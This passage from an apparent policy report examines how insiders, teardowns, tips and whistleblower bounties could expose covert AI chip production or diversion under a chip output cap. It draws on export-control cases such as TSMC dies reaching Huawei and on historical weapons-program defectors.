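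The sample is also small. Even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, 4 anonymous cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true anonymous share of about 4 to 31 percent. And 73 percent of the cases come from the United States, which has a free press and independent courts.

Dyck and his co-authors found that in 82 percent of cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, pushed out or given different duties. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. Half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. The interviewees stood to gain large sums, but as Beri and Baker note, the main motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. People may describe their own motives generously,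 but the interviews suggest that a large reward and a moral motive can coexist.

### Useless tips, repeat lawyers and bypassed managers

Critics of bounties argue that they bury investigators in worthless tips. Excluding tips from the two prolific senders, the SEC received about 15,000 in fiscal 2025 and rewarded 48 people, or roughly three for every thousand tips. This ratio understates the share of useful tips, because the awards relate to older tips and a useful report earns nothing if the penalties stay below $1 million. Someone still has to read every tip, however, and the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals from all sources in fiscal 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

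Some tips are very valuable. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted a new investigation or examination and 20 had significantly helped an existing one. The research on the False Claims Act suggests that larger rewards need not lower the quality of reports, and Dyck and his co-authors found no increase in frivolous lawsuits where employees could expect money.

An inspecting body would probably get far fewer tips than the SEC, because there are fewer than 20 leading fabs, compared with thousands of listed companies. It could also check some tips quickly if they named a building or a lot number. It would still need a way to deal with people who flood it with tips. The SEC can exclude anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it excluded five people in fiscal 2025, but two people still sent it thousands of tips for three years running.

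Another criticism is that a disproportionate share of awards went to clients of lawyers who bring such cases repeatedly, as the legal scholar Alexander Platt showed from agency records in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). He connects this to understaffing. The SEC's whistleblower office had 18 lawyers besides its managers in fiscal 2024, when it received 396 award applications, and a separate office sorts the incoming tips. When officials have little time, a tip from a familiar law firm is more likely to get their attention.

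In defense of this arrangement, the lawyers probably do useful screening. They earn a share of the award, which probably gives them good reason to turn away weak cases, and they probably know what evidence investigators need. But the arrangement disadvantages people who can't get such a lawyer, very likely including an engineer at a fab in a closed country. An inspecting body could reduce this disadvantage by paying independent lawyers to advise informants for free.

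The available data suggest that most whistleblowers still go to their employer first, though companies have long complained that bounties encourage employees to bypass internal compliance departments. According to SEC reports from the program's early years, about 80 percent of the employees who received awards had first reported internally. In the drug company study, 18 of 22 insiders had tried to fix the problem internally. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report inside the organization, and at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. These figures cover only people whose reports produced a result, and employees who go straight to the authorities may be more common among the rest.

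An internal complaint can lead a company to confess. In July 2024, the SEC awarded more than $37 million to a person whose persistent complaints had pushed their employer to investigate and report the misconduct. The SEC then opened its own investigation, with the whistleblower's help. The same could happen at a packaging contractor or memory supplier whose senior managers didn't know that part of the company was handling undeclared chips.

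## How hidden chip production and diversion have come to light

The closest real cases to a breach of a chip cap are violations of US controls on exporting AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Many people took part in the largest violation, and as far as is publicly known, none of them reported it.

### How Huawei kept buying from TSMC

The US government sanctioned Huawei in 2019 and tightened the rules in 2020. The rules apply to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan because the machines there contain American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020. Huawei turned to SMIC, which struggled to get production going, so Huawei also kept buying from TSMC through other companies.

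The best-known case involves Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025) reports that Sophgo ordered a chip whose design matched the one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI chip that any Chinese company mass-produced. Taiwan's economic ministry said TSMC had served the customer since before the 2020 cutoff (Taipei Times, 2024). SemiAnalysis blames TSMC for checking end customers poorly and believes that many other established Chinese design firms also passed wafers to Huawei.

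*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that government officials put the total at more than 2 million dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of these dies, so even the lower estimate implies at least 25,000 wafers. That is 200 times the undeclared batch in the earlier example, but only about one in every 600 wafers that TSMC shipped in 2025.

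TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they work, exposed the scheme. The firm bought one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator cards and sanded down the processor, according to Heise's *Surprise*. Foundries build transistors and wiring to their own dimensions, so analysts with a good microscope can usually tell who made a chip, and TechInsights found that TSMC had made this one.

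Grunewald (2025) recounts in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that TechInsights told TSMC about the findings of its teardown. On October 11, 2024, TSMC established that chips it had made for one customer, Sophgo, had reached Huawei. It stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese authorities, and the press reported the teardown on October 22. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the US government blacklisted it in January 2025. The government also blacklisted PowerAir, a Singapore company, after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that it had diverted TSMC chips to Huawei.

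The date of the first shipment isn't public, but TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, so the scheme lasted at most four years.

### Who knew about the Huawei order

Thousands of TSMC employees may have handled the wafers without needing to know about Huawei. TSMC says in its annual report, quoted by the Taipei Times (2025), that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final users of its chips. Heim argues that TSMC should have stopped the order based on the design alone, because it was plainly an AI chip for a company based in China. Some of TSMC's sales and design-support staff may therefore have had reason for suspicion, though not proof.

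The people with proof worked at Sophgo and Huawei, and included the managers who arranged the orders, the engineers who supplied the design and the staff who received the dies. Huawei was also getting the same processor from SMIC, and engineers who tested dies from both fabs would almost certainly have noticed the difference. Nobody has published a count of the people who had proof, but dozens seems a cautious guess.

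Most of the employees in Taiwan, who could have reported the scheme safely, didn't know about it, so a bounty would have done little there. Most of those who did know lived in a country whose government wanted the chips. Grunewald calculates that an insider who reported the scheme halfway through could have earned more than $150 million under the US bill that these cases helped to prompt, but collecting it would have meant betraying a national champion.

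Memory purchases didn't expose Huawei either. CSIS's industry sources believe Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies, before the United States restricted such sales in December 2024. A Samsung salesperson might have noticed the large orders, but they were legal at the time.

TSMC reported to the authorities only after an outsider had found the evidence, a little like the companies that confessed late in the cartel records. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because TSMC says it did not knowingly supply Huawei. Its report let investigators identify the customer within days, which they could not have done from the teardown alone.

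A teardown would be less useful under an output cap. TechInsights only had to show that TSMC had made the chip, because Huawei was not supposed to have any new ones. A chip made above a cap would be physically identical to a lawful one from the same fab, so the laboratory would also need a register of serial numbers to check it against. A sample could also be harder to get. Huawei sold its cards commercially, but a government could keep covert chips in its own data centers, where nobody could buy them.

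Exposure also came too late to stop Huawei from using the dies. A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Each 910C uses two dies, and CSIS's sources estimate that 75 percent survive packaging, so 2 million dies would make about 750,000 working chips.

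### An anonymous tip in Singapore

On February 26, 2025, Singapore police raided companies that had bought AI servers from American suppliers, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. The prosecutors told the court that the case involved $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, went to Malaysia, and Singapore's government did not know whether they had stayed there.

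Between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Those charged include the group's chief executive, chief financial officer and head of sales. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The latest person charged is a director accused over the purchase of 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. That many purchases would have produced a lot of paperwork, so accountants and shipping clerks probably saw parts of the scheme, whether or not they understood it.

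Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister says only that the tip did not come from any country or sovereign entity. This rules out a foreign intelligence service acting officially, but the informant could have been an employee, a competitor, a disappointed buyer or a private investigator. There is no sign that anyone offered a reward.

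This is the best candidate for a recent chip case that an insider exposed. The circumstances were favorable because the alleged lies were a crime under Singapore's own law and the police wanted to act. The minister stressed that Singapore was enforcing its domestic law, not acting at Washington's request. A cap agreement could follow this approach by requiring every member to criminalize false statements to inspectors. Local police would then have their own reason to follow up a tip, at least where the government was not behind the lie.

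The minister also admitted that Singapore could not see what happened outside its borders and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. An informant at one link in a chip's supply chain can start a case, but someone still has to obtain the records from the other links.

### Applied Materials' route through Korea

The American company Applied Materials is one of the world's largest makers of chipmaking machines. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, warned the company by letter in September 2020 that it needed a license to send certain equipment to SMIC. Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC without a license. It partly built ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into wafers, in the United States, sent them to its Korean subsidiary for final assembly and testing,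 and then shipped them to China.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* alleges 56 violations. The shipments ran from November 2020 to July 2022 and were worth about $126 million. It is unclear what first drew investigators' attention, but the company later told investors that it had received a subpoena in August 2022, the month after the last shipment.

Very little of this trade was physically hidden. Assembly workers in two countries built the machines, freight companies carried them, and SMIC's engineers installed them, so hundreds of people must have known about the shipments. Far fewer could have known that the shipments were illegal, because that depended on whether finishing the machines in Korea had transformed them enough to take them outside the American rules, which an assembler there could not judge. The exporter argued that it had, and BIS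 rejected this argument.

The company's trade specialists were best placed to judge the shipments. BIS (2026) says that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for them no longer work there. Bounty rules modeled on the SEC's would restrict these compliance employees' eligibility for awards. The case also suggests that a cap needs simple rules and a confidential way to ask about them, because an engineer who sees every step of a violation may still believe the lawyers who approved it.

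### Fabs linked to Huawei

The reports that Huawei controls fabs under other companies' names came from outsiders. In August 2023, the American chipmakers' trade association warned its members that Huawei was assembling a network of such fabs, and journalists later used satellite photographs to follow construction at sites in Shenzhen. Competitors had the strongest motive to investigate, because a disguised fab could buy machines that Huawei could not.

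Ownership is harder to trace. Chiang Min-yen, a Taiwanese researcher, told the Taipei Times that outsiders lack the information to tell which companies Huawei really influences. Managers and finance staff at those companies presumably know, so under a cap their evidence could settle a dispute over who owned a plant.

People in the industry already reveal closely held details about Chinese fabs without a bounty. CSIS's sources described how many wafers SMIC's lithography machines could process each month. One source said that only about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on each SMIC wafer were fully functional. An inspector would need this kind of yield figure to catch a fab that reported good chips as scrap. But the sources are anonymous, and they may work for toolmakers or customers instead of SMIC. Talking to a researcher is also much safer than giving documents to an inspecting body, which would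 have to prove its case.

### The smuggling cases of 2026

American prosecutors have brought a series of cases over smuggled AI chips. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

The statement mainly concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department says it opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month. The Justice Department then took over. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says repeated inspections found no violation, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).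 If chips were diverted, neither the quantity nor the number of people involved is public.

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes several other cases. In the largest, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. A scheme of that size would have needed many helpers, but it is unclear whether any of them informed the authorities. In Florida, two men allegedly used a fake real estate company to ship 400 Nvidia chips to China in about four months, before law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

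Suppliers blocked another alleged scheme before any chips moved. Three men tried to order 750 servers in October 2023, supposedly for buyers in Thailand, but one company's compliance checks stopped the sale. A second order for 500 servers also failed. When one of the men drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, another told him to delete those lines, but other people had already seen the details. Those people had no stake in the business yet and could have reported it without losing much. A bounty might work rather well on such people, and a covert chipmaker would also have to approach strangers if it wanted to sell outside the cap.

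Journalists exposed some diversion without help from the authorities. Grunewald mentions three cases from 2024, involving nearly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, that reporters documented by interviewing smugglers, reading procurement records and visiting warehouses. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also relied on procurement records. The buyers apparently did not try to hide their purchases, perhaps because Chinese law did not forbid them.

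### Sources of discovery

The table groups the cases by what first exposed them, as far as the public record allows. Several remain allegations.

| Exposed by | Case | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory teardown | TSMC dies for Huawei | Up to four years |
| Anonymous tip | Singapore servers | About 15 months |
| Government monitoring | Megaspeed | Unclear |
| Suppliers' compliance checks | Servers supposedly bound for Thailand | Blocked before delivery |
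| Journalists | Three H100 smuggling cases of 2024 | Unclear |
| Competitors, journalists and satellite images | Fabs linked to Huawei | Probably years |
| Unclear | Applied Materials and SMIC | About 20 months |
| Unclear | Supermicro co-founder | Unclear |

The table omits undiscovered cases, and there are probably many. A Chinese startup founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s, although Nvidia has never been able to sell them there legally. If that is right, the three cases journalists documented account for less than a tenth of those chips. The missing cases may also differ from the known ones. Huawei's supply from TSMC was discovered because Huawei sold the product openly, so schemes that sold nothing would be underrepresented.

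The table may also understate the role of insiders, because agencies protect their informants. An investigation that officials attribute to "monitoring" could have started with an employee's tip, as could the two cases whose origin is unclear. On the public evidence, though, outsiders with physical samples or trade records have exposed more than insiders have. No informant could have counted on an SEC-style bounty for reporting an export violation, so the table can't show how insiders would respond to one.

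### Engineers who leaked process secrets

Trade-secret cases are better evidence that people inside fabs will take serious risks to pass on information. In 2025, TSMC dismissed several employees over an attempt to obtain details of its 2-nanometer process, then its most advanced. Taiwanese prosecutors investigated under a national security law that protects key chip technology, and a court ordered three suspects detained, according to The Decoder's *US considers tracking AI chips, TSMC fires employees*.

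The alleged recruiter had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker that wanted to sell more of its etching machines for the new process. Prosecutors said that he asked former colleagues, engineers still at TSMC, for confidential data and that they photographed it from their screens. TSMC detected unusual access to its files through routine monitoring. Prosecutors later sought prison sentences of up to 14 years.

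Samsung has lost memory technology to CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. CXMT offered experienced Korean engineers several times their salaries, and early recruits helped bring in former colleagues. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced one former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing on production methods. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people. One engineer had allegedly copied hundreds of production steps into a notebook by hand, because downloads and photographs might have set off an alarm. The prosecutions came years after the leaks, when CXMT was already selling its own memory chips.

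Strict security and long prison terms therefore did not keep even the industry's most valuable secrets inside the fab. The leaks that companies detect are presumably the less careful ones. An informant would also need to smuggle out much less information than a rival, who needs hundreds of exact steps to copy a process. Inspectors could learn where to look from a single page of test results or the location of an undeclared machine.

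But these engineers had an employer waiting for them, which a bounty doesn't provide. If a rival offers an engineer who earns $125,000 three times that salary for five years, the extra pay is worth about $1 million at the discount factor of 0.9, and it starts at once. A bounty with a 21 percent chance of payment would have to be nearly $5 million to match it. An inspecting body might therefore get more for its money by guaranteeing a job and a salary abroad than by advertising a larger bounty.

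The monitoring that caught the TSMC engineers would also put an informant at risk. The software would flag a planner who suddenly opened another department's production logs just as it would flag a thief, and managers could have the planner prosecuted as one. Insiders whose normal work gives them the evidence, such as the test engineer with a log of 6,000 passes, would be much safer.

The recruits from Samsung carried secrets out of South Korea to a company in China that wanted them, and Korean prosecutors could not easily reach them while they stayed there. By contrast, an engineer who reported a covert fab to foreign inspectors would be safe only after leaving the host state, and that state could still reach any relatives who stayed behind.

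## Insiders who exposed secret programs that their own state protected

The danger of reporting covert chip production depends mostly on whether the host government is unaware of it, tolerates it, or ordered it. The government's role also determines who can promise a firm that it won't be punished for confessing.

### Who could grant an amnesty that holds

If a firm is hiding its chip production from its own government as well as the inspectors, amnesty can work much as it does for a cartel. The firm would want promises of amnesty from both the inspecting body and local prosecutors, who could otherwise charge it with tax fraud or false accounting over the hidden sales.

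If the chips crossed a border, the firm could also face a third country's courts. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the network that sold Pakistan's nuclear technology, secretly helped the CIA expose Libya's weapons program in 2003. The New York Times later reported that the agency paid his family as much as $10 million. Tinner still spent more than four years in German and Swiss custody, because the CIA could not bind European prosecutors.

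A government that knowingly ignores covert chip production could grant a valid amnesty, but it would rather not receive the confession, because once the facts are on record, officials have to act or become accomplices. Those officials also control the firm's permits, loans and power supply, so a firm would probably confess only if its foreign business mattered more to it than official goodwill at home.

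Employees who raise concerns may also be ignored. In the 1970s, the Dutch technician Frits Veerman warned that his colleague A. Q. Khan was collecting secrets about uranium centrifuges. Nobody acted on the warning, Veerman lost his job, and Khan took the secrets to Pakistan's bomb program. A Dutch authority did not recognize what Veerman had done until 2020.

If the government ordered the chips, the firm risks punishment at home for confessing to inspectors, but not for making them. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The inspecting body could waive its own fine, but the firm may never have expected to pay it, and the waiver wouldn't protect the managers who signed the confession from punishment at home.

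Suppliers in other countries are easier to reach. A Korean memory maker or a Malaysian packaging contractor answers to its own government, which may support the cap even if the fab's government ordered the breach. If the host state is hostile, the inspecting body should therefore offer amnesty mainly to foreign suppliers.

### Firms that blamed their government

American courts have dealt with firms that said their government had required them to break American law. In 2005, two American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C. The buyers alleged that the companies had fixed the price and quantity of their exports, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2018). Jones Day's *The Cost of Doing Business* (2018) explains that the companies replied that Chinese law required them to coordinate. China's Ministry of Commerce backed them in court.

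A jury found for the buyers in 2013, and the judge tripled the damages to about $147 million. An appeals court threw out the award in 2016, holding that American judges must accept a foreign government's reading of its own law if that reading is reasonable. In June 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, judges owe a foreign government's statement about its law "respectful consideration" but aren't bound by it. They can consider how clear and well supported the statement is, why the government made it, and how transparent its legal system is.

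Conventus Law (2018) warned that companies might no longer be able to rely on this defense. In 2021, however, the appeals court examined Chinese law for itself, concluded by two votes to one that it had required the vitamin makers to fix prices, and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Some defendants had settled earlier, but the rest owed nothing.

A chipmaker with such a defense would have little use for amnesty, and an informant promised a share of its fine would get nothing. However, China's ministry could defend the vitamin makers openly because it treated their coordination as legitimate policy. A government that had secretly ordered extra chips could not support its fab in court without admitting to breaking the agreement. If the government stayed silent, the fab would have to accept the penalty or accuse its own state.

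### A technician at Dimona

Insiders have sometimes exposed programs that their own governments ordered. One was Mordechai Vanunu, a technician and shift manager at Israel's nuclear research center near Dimona. According to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, he thought it immoral to build nuclear weapons without the Israeli public's consent, believed that disclosure would help bring peace, and did not consider himself a traitor. He also had grievances, because he felt that his superiors looked down on him for being born in Morocco and they kept trying to move him to less sensitive work.

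Security officers questioned Vanunu three times in 1984, but the next year he smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs. He then resigned and left the country. In Sydney he met a freelance journalist who told him the story was worth up to $1 million and took it to London's Sunday Times. Vanunu planned to share any money with his church. By one account, the journalist also offered to help the Israeli consulate find a "traitor," hoping to be paid.

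The newspaper flew Vanunu to London, checked his story with weapons experts and showed some of his photographs to the Israeli embassy. By the time it published the story in October 1986, an Israeli agent had lured him to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. As of 2026, Israel still does not let him leave to join his wife in Norway.

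Foreign governments already assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons. The Sunday Times estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most earlier estimates, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*. But Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu had not exposed a violation, and no inspector gained the right to enter Dimona. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

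An inspecting body would also need time to check an engineer's photographs. It should move the engineer to safety first, and be wary of intermediaries who expect a share of the bounty.

### The director of a Soviet institute

The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the closest parallel to covert chip production under a cap. It violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, and its cover was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization whose equipment also had peaceful uses. Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of the program's institutes, in Leningrad, with a staff of about 400.

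The Times' obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) says that Pasechnik at first accepted the work as necessary to keep up with the United States. When he could no longer believe this, he tried to move his institute into medicine. The authorities refused to let him test a possible cancer drug and used the compound to make plague more potent. In October 1989, on a work trip to France, he slipped away from his KGB minder and went to the British embassy in Paris. There is no public record of a reward, but a British government laboratory employed him for ten years. His wife and children later joined him.

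Christopher Davis, who debriefed Pasechnik, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that British intelligence already knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked details, especially about the weapons. Wright (2001) reports in *Vladimir Pasechnik* that officials still treated Pasechnik's account with caution at first because they knew little about him.

The British and American ambassadors protested to Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons program in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to show that senior officials chose to continue the cover-up. That August, the foreign minister told the Americans that his country had no biological weapons.

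Western experts, including Davis, visited four sites in January 1991. At one site, the hosts claimed the light in a test chamber was broken, and one of them grabbed the flashlight Davis tried to use instead. When he asked about dents in the steel door, they blamed workmen with a hammer. The visitors left more suspicious, but without an admission. Russia acknowledged the program only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

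Pasechnik had excellent information, but the Soviet government kept denying it until the Soviet Union collapsed more than two years later. A fab could remove an undeclared batch much faster than the Soviet Union could empty a laboratory, so a tip about chips would be of little use unless inspectors could arrive without warning and copy the records.

The Soviet papers also show that officials may keep secrets from their own leaders. The day after the ambassadors' protest, a senior official sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective history of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. In a chip case, a ministry might have ordered the extra production without telling the officials who negotiated the cap. A report that reached those officials could help inspectors.

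### A chemist who stayed in Moscow

Vil Mirzayanov exposed Novichok, a weapon almost unknown outside Russia. He was a chemist at a secret institute in Moscow, where he headed the department that kept foreign spies from detecting traces of the institute's work. He found toxic substances at 80 times the safe limit. The institute fired him for joining the democratic movement, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’*.

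In September 1992, Mirzayanov and a colleague described a new class of nerve agents, Novichok, in a Moscow newspaper. *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan 1994), a speech to the US Senate, includes an article by David Wise in which Mirzayanov explains that he had come to see his work as a "criminal enterprise."

The security services arrested Mirzayanov the next month. Chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets, so the prime minister added them retroactively in March 1993. Mirzayanov spent about 40 days in prison, some of them for refusing to attend his trial, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. His family lived on small grants from human rights groups.

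Prosecutors dropped the charges against Mirzayanov in March 1994 under pressure from the United States and Germany. The journalist Will Englund recalls that Mirzayanov walked home because he didn't have the bus fare. Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

Mirzayanov's disclosure changed little at first. The Independent noted at the time that the research broke Russian leaders' promises but did not violate any international agreement then in force. The new Chemical Weapons Convention did not list Novichok agents as controlled chemicals, and its members added them only in 2019, the year after attackers used one against a former Russian spy in England.

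Publicity probably saved Mirzayanov from a long prison sentence. Foreign governments could campaign for a scientist who had spoken openly and taken no money. They would find it harder to defend an engineer who had secretly sold production logs to inspectors, even if the engineer's motives were just as good.

### How one departure made Iraq confess

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs. By summer 1995, United Nations inspectors had worked in the country for four years. Iraq had just admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It also threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council made progress toward lifting sanctions by August 31. The dates below come from the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) and UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), which records the inspectors' interview with Kamel.

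| August 1995 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | Kamel leaves Baghdad for Jordan, which gives him asylum |
| 13–14 | Iraq blames him for hiding information and withdraws its ultimatum |
| 17 | Iraq admits that it filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 | Inspectors take possession of a large cache of documents |
| 22 | Inspectors interview Kamel for about three hours |

Iraq made these admissions before the inspectors had interviewed Kamel. It couldn't know what he would tell them, so it disclosed first, much as a cartel member confesses when it fears that a partner will. A senior manager who fled a covert fab might prompt similar admissions from a host state that, like Iraq, still wanted something from the inspectors.

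Iraq also claimed that Kamel had deceived its leaders. A government that ordered covert production could similarly blame the fab's managers once the production was exposed. This would let it return to compliance without admitting guilt, and managers who expected to be blamed would have a reason to confess first.

The new information also exposed a deception that resembles reporting good chips as scrap. Iraq had declared that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but it had destroyed only 83. It inflated the count to hide that it was making its own missile engines. In December the United Nations (1995) reported that the disclosures had greatly sped up the inspectors' work. The United Nations (1999) divided the inspections into the periods before and after Kamel left.

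Kamel told the inspectors that he wanted Iraq to return to normal, and he complained in a television interview about Saddam's incompetent ministers. He is not known to have received any money. In February 1996, intermediaries persuaded him that Saddam had forgiven him, and he went home. Saddam's promise did not protect him, and he was killed within days, possibly by relatives avenging the family's honor.

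Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. American officials cited him as evidence that the weapons still existed, but searches after the 2003 invasion supported his account. Kamel called another defector, Khidir Hamza, a "professional liar," and Hamza's claim that Iraq's nuclear program was still active turned out to be false. An inspecting body would need to check exiles' claims and publish enough that governments could not easily misuse them.

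### Secrets that lasted

These four cases make disclosure look more common than it is. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik left, and the University of Maryland research center CISSM (2013) calls him the first major defector from the Soviet program.

Accounts of Biopreparat's size range from several thousand people to tens of thousands. With 30,000 insiders, the method Grimes used to estimate leak rates gives each insider a chance of about 1.5 in a million of talking in a given year. If only 3,000 understood what they were working on, the chance rises to about 15 in a million. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders at a fab would report it within three years is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent.

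Some programs ended without any insider exposing them publicly. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them, and its president disclosed them to the public in 1993. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret, although no Syrian employee had come forward.

Soviet scientists could be shot for treason, and few could travel, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how engineers in Taiwan or South Korea would act. It is a better guide to how engineers would act at a fab that secretly makes chips on the orders of an authoritarian government.

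### What a fab employee risks today

The main chipmaking countries in Asia have all tightened their secrecy laws since 2022. The table shows the rules that would matter most to someone who reported a fab to a foreign authority.

| | Main offence | Prison term | Limits on staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization | Usually 5 to 10 years; life or death in the gravest cases | Staff with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and limits continue for a time after they leave the job |
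| Taiwan | Leaking core technology secrets for a foreign state or a body it controls | 5 to 12 years | Some staff on government-funded core technology need approval to visit mainland China, for up to three years after leaving |
| South Korea | Leaking national core technology abroad | At least 3 years | Firms can restrict designated specialists from joining foreign competitors and, if they suspect a leak, request their travel records |

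China's law is the most dangerous for an informant. State secrets can include economic and scientific information, and since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has also covered other documents and data that bear on national security or interests. The law could therefore cover a test log that nobody had marked secret. The authorities can also stop citizens from leaving the country if they believe those citizens might endanger national security once abroad.

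Colleagues have a financial reason to report an informant. Since 2022, China's Ministry of State Security has offered rewards for reporting threats to national security, with 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for the most valuable tips. This is far less than a $10 million bounty, but a colleague takes almost no risk to earn it. South Korean law also provides for rewards to people who report technology leaks.

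Taiwan and South Korea wrote their laws to stop engineers from selling secrets to competitors, as in the TSMC and Samsung cases. If these governments joined a cap, they could exempt reports to inspectors without weakening that protection. Until they did, prosecutors might treat an engineer's report as a leak. A Taiwanese engineer could still fly to Europe to meet an inspector, since the special travel rule applies only to mainland China.

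### Liu Meng-Lin and Siemens

A foreign country's whistleblower law may not help much either, as Liu Meng-Lin found when he sued Siemens over his dismissal. Liu, who is Taiwanese, was a compliance officer in the healthcare division of Siemens China. According to *Second Circuit* (Gordon, 2014), he discovered that colleagues were making improper payments to officials in North Korea and China to sell medical equipment.

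Liu argued that the SEC's bounty covers whistleblowers abroad, so the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation should cover them too. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2014. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014), the judges reasoned that even if the bounty did apply abroad, there was no sign that Congress wanted to regulate how foreign employers treat foreign staff outside the United States.

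Dodd-Frank entitles a successful plaintiff to reinstatement and twice the lost pay. An engineer in the United States who earned $125,000 a year and spent two years out of work could claim $500,000, but someone in Liu's position would get nothing. In 2018 the Supreme Court also limited this protection to people who had reported to the SEC before the retaliation, and Liu went to the SEC only after losing his job.

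The ruling would affect many potential informants about covert chips, including staff at Chinese packaging plants and Taiwanese fabs. A cap agreement could require each member to protect them under its own employment law. This protection would work in a country whose courts were willing to rule against the fab.

### What money can and cannot offset

A bounty can replace a lost income fairly easily. The engineer in the earlier examples would lose about $1 million by giving up a career, and moving a family abroad might add $300,000. The inspecting body could cover both for about the price of 42 H100s. It would do better to guarantee this money than to add it to the bounty, because an engineer with only a 21 percent chance of collecting would need the bounty to rise by more than $6 million to make up for $1.3 million in certain losses.

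Offsetting the risk of prison requires a much larger bounty. Suppose an engineer sees a 10 percent chance of a life sentence and would pay $50 million to avoid one. That adds $5 million to the expected cost of speaking and nearly $24 million to the necessary bounty. A large payment could also weaken the engineer's defense, because prosecutors could present it as proof of spying for money.

Relatives who stay behind are even harder to protect. When the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky fled to Britain in 1985, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered not to expel all the agents he had exposed if his wife and daughters could join him, the Durango Herald reports. Moscow refused, and the KGB watched the family around the clock for six years. An inspecting body would have even less to trade. It could try to move an engineer's parents and siblings in advance, but some might refuse to go, and each person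 who knew the plan could reveal it.

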